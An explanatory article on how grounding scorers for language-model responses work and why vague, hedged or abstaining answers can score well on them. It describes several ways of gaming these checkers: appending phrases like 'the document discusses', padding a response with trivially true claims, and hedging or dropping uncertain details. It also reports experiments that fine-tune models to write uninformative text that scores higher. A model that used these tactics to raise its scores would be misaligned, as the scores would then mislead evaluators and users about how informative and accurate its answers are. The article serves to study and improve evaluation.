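# Vague, hedged and abstaining answers that score well on grounding checks

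## How grounding scorers grade a response against its source

A grounding scorer is an automatic method for grading how far a source supports a language model's response. The source is the document or passages that the response should be based on, such as a report to summarise, a manual or contract to answer questions about, or passages that a search engine has just fetched. Writing replies from fetched passages is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Even when given a source, models still add content that it does not support, which is called hallucination. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on one public leaderboard for summaries, in October 2026, hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% across the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

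Checking responses by hand is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Developers therefore leave most of the checking to software, which looks only for statements that the source does not support. A response that makes few definite claims gives the software little to flag, so it can score high while telling the reader almost nothing. How easily this happens depends a good deal on the details of the scoring.

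### Entailment and claims

Most scorers are based on entailment. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. An obituary that gives a woman's age at death as 92 entails that she lived past 90, and it contradicts a summary that says she died at 87. If the summary says she died of a stroke and the obituary doesn't mention the cause, researchers call the relation neutral.

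Grounding scorers judge a response only against its source. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of twelve scorers, counts a text as consistent only if all its factual content agrees with the source. A correct fact that the model remembered from elsewhere therefore fails, and a mistake copied from the source passes.

A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a response. *Wyvern* (2026), a paper on generating reports with citations, notes that some researchers treat each sentence as a claim, while others split sentences into "atomic facts", each holding one piece of information. This choice can greatly change a response's score.

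### A worked example

Suppose the source is a short company report:

> Revenue fell from $100 million to $88 million in Q3. The Ohio plant closed for five weeks, costing $9 million. A retail contract lapsed, costing $3 million.

A user asks why revenue fell. A good answer needs five facts: the closure, how long it lasted, how much it cost, the lapsed contract, and how much that cost. Here are five possible answers.

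- **A:** "The Ohio plant closed for five weeks, costing $9 million, and a retail contract lapsed, costing $3 million."
- **B:** The same sentence, with "six weeks" in place of "five weeks".
- **C:** "The company faced challenges that reduced its revenue."
- **D:** "A plant closure may have played a part."
- **E:** "The report does not say why."

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give an answer much like Answer C as an example of a response that is fully grounded in its document but fails to address the request.

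### How the scorers reach a verdict

**Entailment classifiers** are the most direct method. These are models trained to sort pairs of texts into "entailed" and "not entailed". Honovich and colleagues trained one with 11 billion parameters on a public set of labelled pairs. They gave it the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, and used the probability of entailment as the score. Answer B should score low because it has one wrong word.

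In the same comparison, the best scorers all did worse once the source ran past about 200 words. SummaC, an older scorer, tries to avoid this problem by splitting both texts into sentences. It computes an entailment probability for every pair of source sentence and response sentence, keeps the highest value for each response sentence, and averages those values. A scorer of this type may mark down a correct response such as Answer A, which joins facts from two sentences of the report, because no single source sentence entails it. In a longer response, the average can also hide one false sentence among many true ones. Honovich and colleagues suggest taking the minimum instead, though this also rejects more acceptable responses.

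**Question answering** is a less direct method. One model picks out a phrase in the response, say "six weeks" in answer B, and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "How long did the Ohio plant close?" A second model answers the question from the source alone and returns "five weeks", or "no answer" if the source doesn't contain one. The scorer compares the two answers, repeats this for other phrases and combines the results. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, note that a badly worded question or a wrong answer to a good one makes the verdict unreliable, and that running the extra models is costly.

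FActScore and many commercial tools use **claim extraction followed by checking**. A language model breaks the response into claims, and then the same model or another one checks each claim against the source. The response is split up because a single sentence often contains several claims. Min and colleagues found that sentences from the 2023 version of ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their automated version estimated human checkers' scores with an error of under 2%. The method treats all claims as equally important, so in answer A the length of the closure counts as much as the closure itself.

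The extraction step also determines which claims go unchecked. *RankJudge* (2026), a paper on testing such judges, includes a judge prompt that tells the model to ignore hedges and to leave out claims that something is absent from the source, unless the source directly contradicts them. Such instructions are directly relevant to answers D and E.

**Prompted language-model judges** grade a response in a single step. A general-purpose model receives the source, the user's request and the response, with written instructions for deciding whether the response is grounded. Jacovi and colleagues used three such judges on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and averaged their scores, since models tend to favour their own output. They tried seven prompts on each judge and kept the one that agreed best with human labels. Even with those prompts, the judges passed between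 32% and 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, switched to two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which agreed with human raters on 76% and 72% of 320 test responses.

Developers mix these methods. Ragas, a software library for testing RAG systems, documents a version of its *Faithfulness* metric in which a language model extracts the claims and a small trained classifier checks them. The public test for that second step is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which each item is a document, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "not supported". By November 2026, the top five models on its leaderboard were all "decision models", which answer typed questions with a probability and write no text. The best of them reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of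 supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, combined three models and got 79.51%, a statistical tie. Two of the three, used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but rejected only about 67% of the unsupported ones.

A strong checker misses about a third of unsupported claims. Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the labels. Honovich and colleagues re-read 100 random examples from their own collection and found that human annotators had mislabelled 10. Better checkers and cleaner labels would catch more answers like B, but they would not catch C, because passing C is the correct judgment about entailment.

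### From verdicts to a score

Once each claim has a verdict, the usual score is the share of claims that the source supports:

support precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

Many tools and papers call this faithfulness. The alternative, used by the FACTS benchmark, is all-or-nothing grading, in which a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The five answers score as follows.

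| Answer | Supported claims | Support precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all five facts) | 5 of 5 | 1 | pass |
| B ("six weeks") | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | fail |
| C ("challenges") | 1 of 1 | 1 | pass |
| D ("may have played a part") | 1 of 1 | 1 | pass |
| E ("does not say why") | 0 of 0, or 0 of 1 | undefined, or 0 | depends on the judge |

Answer B would serve the user far better than C or D, but it scores below both under either rule. E's score depends on whether the scorer treats the sentence as a claim. If it does, the claim is false, since the report gives two reasons. Otherwise, there are no claims to divide by, so the score is undefined. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only over the prompts that a model answers.

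The 0.8 for B assumes the scorer split the sentence into five claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation of a commercial scoring service, treats a sentence as one claim and requires the source to entail all of it. In its example, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, gets no credit even though the part about Winslet is correct. B is a single sentence, so under this rule one wrong word would lower its score from 0.8 to about 0.

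Min and colleagues object to strict grading because it discards information, giving zero both to a biography with two thirds of its claims supported and to one with a tenth. Strict grading has some justification, since a reader of answer B can't tell which of the five details is wrong. But it also penalizes detailed answers more. Suppose a model gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Its expected support precision is 0.95 however much it writes. Under all-or-nothing grading, it passes 95% of the time with one claim, 77% with five (0.95⁵) and 36% with twenty.

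Length doesn't affect support precision in that calculation, but only because every claim there is equally likely to be supported. In practice, exact figures are easier to get wrong than general statements, so a model can raise its support precision by dropping its lowest-confidence claims. The formula doesn't account for dropped claims. An evaluator would need to measure coverage to catch them, meaning the share of the needed facts that the response states correctly. Some evaluators at least publish the number of claims next to the score. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic data, does so because a model that makes more specific claims is subject to more checks.

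### Demanding support, or only penalising contradiction

Scorers also differ in how they treat claims the source doesn't address. Suppose someone adds to answer A the invented sentence "A strike at a supplier also hurt sales." The report neither supports nor contradicts it. A support-based scorer counts the claim as a failure, which lowers the score to 5 out of 6, or 0.83. *It's All Training* follows this rule, sorting claims into supported, contradicted and inconclusive and giving credit only for the supported ones. A contradiction-based scorer subtracts only for claims the source contradicts, so the answer still scores 1.

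A metric's name does not show which rule it applies. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the official documentation of a metric from another testing library, defines a claim as truthful if it does not contradict any fact in the retrieved text. The `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting, off by default, withholds credit from undecided claims. An answer further down the page seems to conflict with this, stating that a real-world truth missing from the retrieved text "still counts as unfaithful". But the definition and the default setting imply that such a claim gets credit, and a user's experience supports that reading. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, eyanpen describes a detailed technical answer whose retrieved source was little more than a table of contents. The judge returned "idk" (I don't know) for all 20 claims, and the metric gave the answer 1.00. With the penalty on, the formula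 would have given it 0.00.

DeepEval's scoring also depends on the mode. When a decision model judges the whole response in one request, DeepEval uses separate questions for support and contradiction and gives the support question twice the weight.

Support-based scoring is the safer rule for anyone worried about invented claims, but C and D pass under either rule because the source entails them.

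### What people use the scores for

Grounding scorers are most visible in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The hallucination rates quoted at the start come from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. Each model summarises the same set of articles, a classifier scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara also lists each model's answer rate, so that readers can see whether a model improved its ranking by declining to summarise. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, dates the leaderboard to 2023.

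Developers can also use scorers to filter example responses and train a model only on those that pass. In a live chatbot, a scorer can screen each reply before the user sees it. Google Cloud advertises checks that take less than half a second, which is fast enough for this.

The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, receives a score for it and shifts towards text that scores higher. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used one entailment classifier for both of these last two uses. For a comparison model, the researchers removed training summaries that the classifier judged were not entailed by their source. For their main method, they set the reward to the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to "entailed", so a summary received a higher reward when the classifier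 rated it more likely to be supported by the source.

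## Why vague statements pass an entailment check

A reward that rises with the probability of entailment cannot fall when a writer weakens a statement, as long as the scorer estimates that probability correctly. Entailment is transitive, so if a source entails a statement h, and h entails a weaker statement h′, the source also entails h′. For example, if a company report entails that the Ohio plant closed for five weeks, it also entails that the plant closed for more than a month, and that some plant closed.

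The rule carries over to a scorer that deals in probabilities. Whenever h is true, h′ is true too, and h′ may also be true in some situations where h is false:

P(h′ | source) = P(h | source) + P(h′ true and h false | source)

The last term can't be negative, so P(h′ | source) is at least as large as P(h | source). The extreme case is a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation, such as "Either a plant closed or no plant closed." Every source entails a tautology, even a source on an unrelated subject.

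Writers usually weaken a statement by leaving out a detail, but this fails under a negation. Removing "Ohio" from "No Ohio plant closed" gives "No plant closed", which is a stronger claim. The rule also covers only one statement at a time. Removing a supported claim from a response that contains an error lowers the response's support precision. Answer B, for example, would drop from 0.8 to 0.75 if it lost one of its four supported claims.

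A model can raise its score by weakening the doubtful claim and keeping the safe ones. If answer B said "more than a month" instead of the wrong "six weeks", all five of its claims would pass. A reader would probably welcome that change, since a true rough figure is better than a false exact one. But the answer would score just as high if the report gave the exact figure and the model left it out.

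### Measuring what a weak statement leaves out

An entailment score doesn't measure how informative a statement is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) proposed such a measure in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, where a statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four types, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "The first person is female" is true in 32 of them, while "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" is true in only 4.

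Let P(h) be the probability that a statement is true before anyone looks at the evidence. The theory has two measures of content:

cont(h) = 1 − P(h)

inf(h) = −log₂ P(h)

If all 64 results are equally likely, the statement about the first person alone has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. The statement about two people has a cont of 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also construct the weakest statements that aren't tautologies, each of which rules out only one result. These have a cont of 0.016 and an inf of about 0.02 bits. A tautology has a value of zero on both measures.

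The two measures always rank statements in the same order, but they add up differently. "The first person is female" and "The first person is young" each have a cont of 0.5 and carry 1 bit. A sentence joining them carries 2 bits but has a cont of only 0.75. The logarithmic measure is therefore easier to use for totalling independent facts.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel derive a theorem that is the counterpart of the weakening rule. If one statement implies another, the implied statement is at least as probable and has no more content. So weakening a statement never lowers its support or adds to its content. The table applies this to the company report. The probabilities in its second column are invented to represent the guesses of someone who has not yet opened the report.

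| Statement | Probability before reading | Support from the report | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ohio plant closed for five weeks, costing $9 million. | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 10.0 |
| The Ohio plant closed for more than a month. | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 6.6 |
| A plant closed for a time. | 0.125 | 1 | 0.875 | 3.0 |
| Something at the company changed. | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either a plant closed or no plant closed. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

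An entailment scorer returns only the third column, where all five statements tie. The table also shows that a writer can sometimes have both support and content. Content depends on a statement's probability before reading the source, and support on its probability afterwards, so a detail copied correctly from the source is high in both content and support. A writer who is unsure of the detail has to choose between them.

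Content can't simply replace support as the score, because it doesn't measure truth. A contradiction rules out every possibility, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, calling such a sentence "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives a more everyday example, in which a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200 people" is true, but the false statement is more informative and would lead to a better food order. A grounding scorer with the guest list as its source would fail the first statement and pass the second, much as it ranks answer B below answer C.

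The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to repair the theory by counting only true statements as information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he measures how far a statement is from an exact description of the situation, on a scale where 0 is exact, 1 is a tautology and −1 is a contradiction. A true statement at distance θ has informativeness 1 − θ². A statement can therefore fail through what the encyclopedia's diagram labels "inaccuracy" or "vacuity", and grounding scorers measure only inaccuracy.

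These theories are hard to apply directly to a chatbot's answers. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's language has a fixed list of individuals and yes-or-no properties, so it cannot express measurable quantities such as a length or a sum of $9 million. Content in these theories also doesn't depend on the question asked. A precise sentence about the weather in Ohio would have a lot of content but be useless to someone asking about revenue.

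### What a model can expect from stating a detail

Suppose a model gets a detail right with probability p, and a perfect scorer checks it. Stating the detail earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected score is p. A vaguer version that is true either way always earns 1. The vaguer version therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is below 1, and the two tie when p is 1.

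How much the model gains by being vague depends on how the scorer combines its verdicts. Suppose the model is sure of four of the five facts in answer A and has a 60% chance of getting the fifth, the length of the closure, right. If it states the length, its expected score is (4 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.92 under support precision and 0.6 under all-or-nothing grading. If it writes "for a time" instead, it scores 1 under both rules.

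Checkers' mistakes weaken the incentive to be vague. Suppose a checker accepts a true claim with probability a and a false one with probability b, and the model gets a detail right with probability p. Stating the detail scores pa + (1 − p)b on average. If the checker accepts vague true claims as often as detailed ones, the vague version scores a, so the gain from vagueness is (1 − p)(a − b). Hobbs and Hinson combined several checkers, two of which accepted about 89% of supported claims and about 33% of unsupported ones. For a detail that the model gets right 90% of the time, the gain is 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.06, compared with 0.1 under a perfect checker. Vagueness therefore gains more under better checkers, because they accept fewer wrong details.

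The same incentive appears when an evaluator compares short answers with a known correct one. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate it with Einstein's birthday. A model's sampled answers disagree about the day and month but all imply 1879. If accuracy is the only measure, "1879" scores as well as the correct full date and is less likely to be wrong. For another of their questions, who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the list of correct answers runs from Alistair MacLean to "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist".

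Ellinger and Groh add a second measure that rewards precision. A correct answer scores higher the further it narrows down a thousand-year window, an error scores −1, and giving no answer scores 0. By their formula, a correct day scores 1 and a correct year about 0.54. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give the full date only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right, because the expected score for the date, p − (1 − p), reaches 0.54 at p = 0.77. Plain accuracy has no such threshold, so the year is the safer answer whenever the model has any doubt about the date.

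### Generic replies and older scorers

All of this assumes that the scorer follows the rules of probability, and language models often don't. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, built a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with a more specific and a more general version, and asked seven models how probable each version was. GPT-4o rated the general version above the original in 74% to 83% of pairs, depending on the method used to get the ratings, and the average over all seven models was about 72%. The models rated the specific version below the original only 58% of the time. Some of these failures may be ties, because Freedman and Toni counted a pair as correct only if the two ratings differed in the right direction.

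Models also sometimes give a stronger claim a higher probability than the weaker claim it implies. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass by a certain date. In a separate chat, it gave an 80% chance of at least 75%. Neither experiment gave the models a source to check against, and having one ought to make the task easier. Still, whether a given scorer favours vague statements has to be tested, because logic alone can't settle it.

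In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022) tested older scorers on a large set of chatbot replies. They trained four dialogue models, including GPT-2 and T5, on three collections of document-based conversations and gathered 12,288 replies. Three people read each reply next to its source and sorted it into one of three categories, with the majority deciding. The resulting benchmark is called BEGIN.

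| Category | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | The source supports everything in the reply | 23.5% |
| Not attributable | At least some of the reply lacks support | 70.1% |
| Generic | Too bland or unspecific to share new information | 6.4% |

Besides vague statements, the generic category includes greetings such as "Hello there!" and admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know about that". Dziri and colleagues gave generic replies their own category because they considered them part of normal conversation and less harmful than an invented fact. They thought a good scorer should rank a generic reply above an unsupported one.

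Scorers that count the words or phrases a reply shares with its source gave fully attributable replies the highest median scores, but they put generic replies below unattributable ones. So did scorers that compare the two texts using a neural network's representation of their meaning. Q², a question-answering scorer, gave generic and unattributable replies scores too similar to tell them apart.

The blandest replies did worst, but this doesn't contradict the weakening argument, because these scorers respond heavily to copied wording and don't test entailment. A generic reply copies very little. Dziri and colleagues found that unsupported replies which reused phrases from the source scored higher on average than fully supported replies in fresh words. Someone trying to fool such a scorer would do better to borrow the source's vocabulary than to be vague. With Q², the reason is probably that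 a reply like "Hello there!" contains little to generate a question about.

They also trained classifiers to sort replies into the three categories. The best, a T5 model trained on about 8,000 examples made for the purpose, reached a macro-F of 45.9%. Macro-F combines how often a classifier's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, giving each category equal weight. The researchers generated the training examples of generic replies by running GPT-2 at a low temperature, which makes it favor its most probable words.

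T5 and RoBERTa classifiers trained only on a standard entailment dataset scored about 35% and 36%. These scores are low partly because the researchers mapped the "neutral" label to "generic". An invented detail that the source never mentions is also neutral, but the human annotators labeled such replies "not attributable". A vague summary that the source entails would count as attributable. The low scores therefore show that the classifiers could not reproduce the three categories, but they are weaker evidence of how the classifiers treat a statement like answer C.

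### Raising a score with empty text

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested more directly whether text with no content can score highly. They found that two-word phrases such as "the document" and "document discusses" were unusually common in the summaries that existing scorers rated highest, and they combined these two into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary entails information in the document. They scored each string alone in place of a summary, and again appended to a real one.

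SummaC and three models trained specifically for evaluation (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) rated the strings alone more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries they replaced. Adding the strings to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck gave the claim that water has a "structural memory" a score of 0.005, which rose to 0.49 when "The document discusses" was added after the claim.

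The weakening rule explains only part of this. "The document discusses" is not a complete statement, so no source can entail it, and adding it gives the claim about water no more support. The scorers had probably learned to associate such phrases with faithful summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that strings like these may be unlike anything in the scorers' training data, but point out that people use these tools on arbitrary text.

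Of the scorers, only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency, both gave nearly the same scores when the strings were present and reliably scored corrected summaries higher. But it tended to rely on its training knowledge. When the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts, it rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for unaltered sources. This tendency could also favour vague answers, because a truism such as "Companies face many pressures" is consistent with general knowledge, whatever the source contains.

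Claim-based scorers have a different weakness because they average over claims. If 5 of a response's 10 claims are supported, adding 15 trivially true ones raises its support precision from 0.5 to 0.8 without correcting anything. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography that repeats ten times that Joe Biden is a human, which would get a perfect score.

They also fine-tuned models to write this way. To make the training data, they wrote sample biographies made of obvious facts and had the language model Mistral-7B produce many more in the same style. Under FActScore, Mistral's normal biographies scored 54.0% and the uninformative ones 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training.

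In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and then added uninformative sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals. Uninformative text was less effective on medical questions, where answers were checked against web search results. Mistral's uninformative answers scored 83.6%, compared with 83.4% for its normal answers, and GPT-2 scored only 49.5%. To score well, a model still has to produce something obvious that the checker can confirm, even if only by guessing.

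### Current language-model judges

Language models have become much better at noticing empty answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), some models grading quiz answers, notably Llama 2 70B, marked a significant number of answers correct when the whole answer was "Yes" or "Sure". *HandsOnAid* (2026), a paper on a first-aid assistant, tested four recent judges: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. It mixed 45 control answers in with the real ones, including some that sounded clear but were unhelpful. All four judges scored every control within the expected range. The range for the unhelpful answers was generous, at 0 to 3 out of 5. More importantly, the judges had a reference answer and a quality rubric, so they were told to assess more than whether a source supported the answer.

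Judges with narrower instructions still give high scores to some answers that say little. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of short interpretations of what people had said. In some cases the machine judge gave top marks for faithfulness to interpretations that repeated the topic of the original and added almost nothing, while people rated them as weak. It also marked down inferences that people considered accurate, because the speaker had not stated them outright. Both errors would push a model optimized for this judge's ratings towards bland restatement. These were individual cases, so they don't show how often a judge makes either mistake.

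A judge's instructions can also exempt vague answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a judge prompt with the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." The prompt classes such answers as incorrect instead, which is reasonable if the results include both categories. If they include only hallucinations, a vague answer can pass even when it is wrong, which the weakening rule does not allow.

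How a scorer treats filler also depends on what it counts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared two ways of checking image captions against reference descriptions, across 14 models. A word-overlap measure ranked one wordy model last, with a precision of 0.313. Claude Haiku 4.5, which extracted claims and checked each one, ranked the same model first, with 0.879. That model's captions were about seven times as long as another's but contained only 1.35 times as many claims. The overlap measure penalized the extra words, while the claim-based judge ignored text that made no factual claim and left interpretive claims it could not verify out of the calculation.

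Scorers based on word overlap therefore tend to mark vague answers down, and vagueness gains little against a capable judge that also grades how well a response answers the question. It works on entailment classifiers, claim-based scorers and language-model judges that grade support alone, but only if the answer makes a claim that the source entails. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The source does entail Answer C, so a more capable judge of support should pass it more reliably than a weak one. The FACTS benchmark of Jacovi and colleagues rejects such answers only because it has a separate eligibility check.

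## How hedged statements are scored

Answer D, "A plant closure may have played a part", names a real cause from the company report but weakens the claim with a hedge (wording such as "may", "suggests" or "around"). Scorers treat hedges less consistently than vague statements like answer C, partly because different hedges change a claim in different ways.

### Four kinds of hedge

On the usual reading, a possibility hedge such as "A fire may have closed the Ohio plant" is true as long as the available evidence does not rule out a fire. The company report gives no cause for the closure, so the sentence is true relative to the report. So are "A flood may have closed the plant" and even "A fire may not have closed the plant". A statement and its opposite can't normally both be true, but when both are hedged with "may", a source that doesn't address the matter is compatible with both. The hedged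 sentence is false only if the source excludes the possibility, which is uncommon because few documents list things that did not happen.

A strict checker could object that the report's silence about a fire does not support the sentence. The report could be complete and correct even if a fire service's log rules out a fire. A contradiction-based scorer still passes the sentence, while a support-based one may pass or fail it, depending on how the judge reads "may". Answer D avoids this dispute because the report makes a stronger claim than D. The report gives the closure as a cause, so by the weakening argument it also entails that the closure may have been one. D misleadingly suggests that the report leaves the question open, but an entailment check ignores that suggestion because it is not part of D's truth conditions.

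Attribution ("The report suggests that the closure reduced revenue") turns a claim about the world into a claim about what someone wrote. This matters to a fact-checker working from the open web, because the new claim can be true even if the report is wrong. It matters less for a grounding scorer, which compares the response with the report either way. The exception is when the source cites other people's views. "Analysts blame the closure" supports a response that attributes the view to analysts, but not one that presents it as fact.

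An approximation such as "around six weeks" is true for a range of values with no exact limits. If Answer B had put "around" before its wrong number, it might have passed, depending on whether the judge considers five close enough to six.

Ranges and disjunctions are easier to judge true or false than vague statements. "Five or six weeks" is true if either figure is right, so its probability is the sum of the two. A model that gives five weeks a 60% chance and six weeks a 35% chance has, by its own estimate, a 95% chance of being right if it names both.

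### What a claim extractor does with "may"

The extractor in a claim-based scorer can keep a hedge, remove it, or drop the whole sentence as uncheckable. For example, suppose the company report also said, "A second contract may lapse in Q4."

| Sentence in the response | If the extractor keeps the hedge | If it strips the hedge | If it drops the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A plant closure may have played a part." | supported | supported | not counted |
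| "A second contract may lapse in Q4." | supported | unsupported | not counted |
| "A fire may have closed the plant." | depends on the judge | unsupported | not counted |

Removing the hedge doesn't change the result for answer D, because the claim is also true without it. But it makes the sentence about the second contract fail, even though that sentence copies the report's caution exactly.

*VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against patient records, keeps hedged statements when it extracts claims. Its prompt defines a claim as a single assertion, which may be a fact or a hypothesis that the text raises. The checker must still compare the modal verb in the claim with the one in the evidence. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people verified claims against search results, and one of three annotators would not accept that parents "can" choose a baby's eye colour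 because the results only showed that they "could".

When a claim splitter strips a hedge, it is more likely by accident than by design. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a claim splitter with automatic checks for lost names, dates and numbers. None of its rule-based checks detects a lost "may", so whether the word is kept depends on the model that does the splitting.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give a rough upper limit on how often extractors drop hedges. They ran four extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and asked a model whether the original sentence, read in context, entailed each extracted claim. A claim that had lost its "may" should fail this test, as should claims with other errors. The failure rate was 0.8% for VeriScore's extractor, 1.0% for their own (Claimify), 3.4% for SAFE and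 10.9% for DnD. These are shares of all claims, most of which probably had no hedge to lose, so the rate among hedged claims could be much higher.

VeriScore is the clearest example of the third outcome, dropping the sentence. A model reads each sentence of a response, with a few neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only "verifiable" claims. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with any time and place needed to identify it. The prompt excludes opinions, advice and hypotheticals such as "would be". If a sentence contains no such claims, the model returns "No verifiable claim." One worked example quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett saying "you can't get your youth back", and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The sample answer keeps the quotation and omits the speculation. VeriScore checks the extracted claims against Google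 results instead of a supplied source, but a grounding scorer could use the same extraction step.

Song and colleagues had good reason to make VeriScore selective. SAFE, an earlier scorer, extracted claims even from statements like "I am 1000% better." Three annotators compared the two extractors' output on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. But VeriScore leaves a lot unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson found that it extracted something from only 67.8% of the sentences that people had labelled as containing a factual claim, compared with 99.5% for SAFE and 93.9% for Claimify. SAFE also extracted claims from over 90% of the sentences labelled as containing none. The study doesn't show how many of the sentences VeriScore missed were hedged.

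A dropped sentence is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of support precision. If the model hedged the one wrong claim in answer B heavily enough for the extractor to drop it, the score would rise from 0.8 to 1. VeriScore limits this effect by combining precision with a count of supported claims, so a response with no supported claims scores zero. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Other projects filter without that safeguard. For example, *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, removes speculative statements after extraction.

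### The "no_rad" label

The FACTS Grounding judges have a similar exemption. For two of the three original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt that tells the judge to label every sentence in a response as `supported`, `unsupported`, `contradictory` or `no_rad`. The `no_rad` label is for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. The prompt's example is "Enjoy your fruit!" A response passes if all its claims are grounded or need no grounding.

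Answer D could plausibly get three of these labels. A judge that applies entailment logic would choose `supported`. One that treats "may have played a part" as an opinion or a disclaimer would choose `no_rad`, and D would still pass. But the prompt also requires strictness and an excerpt that fully entails the sentence, so a judge could choose `unsupported`. The prompt has no rule for hedged factual claims, so the outcome depends on the judge model.

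The exemption also covers responses that make no claims, for which support precision is undefined. A response made up entirely of `no_rad` sentences contains no ungrounded claims, so it passes the grounding stage, and only the separate eligibility check can reject it.

### Judges that mark down uncertain wording

A check based on entailment alone would not penalise hedging, but language-model judges often do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER to measure this. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to trivia and search questions, and that people had already marked right or wrong. They had GPT-4o add common expressions of certainty or uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", and edited the results by hand. Five judges then marked each version against a reference answer. The table shows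 how often each judge accepted GPT-4's 844 correct answers.

| Judge | Plain wording | Uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Uncertain wording barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% with plain wording and 87.0% with uncertain wording. GPT-4o's accuracy at rejecting wrong answers rose from 82.1% to 88.6% when the answers sounded unsure, but this was because it rejected more unsure answers, whether right or wrong.

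Uncertain wording could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither expressed doubt. When the researchers added uncertain wording to only the stronger model's answers, that model won 22.8%. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models grading answers to job interview questions also rated confident answers above hedged ones with equivalent content.

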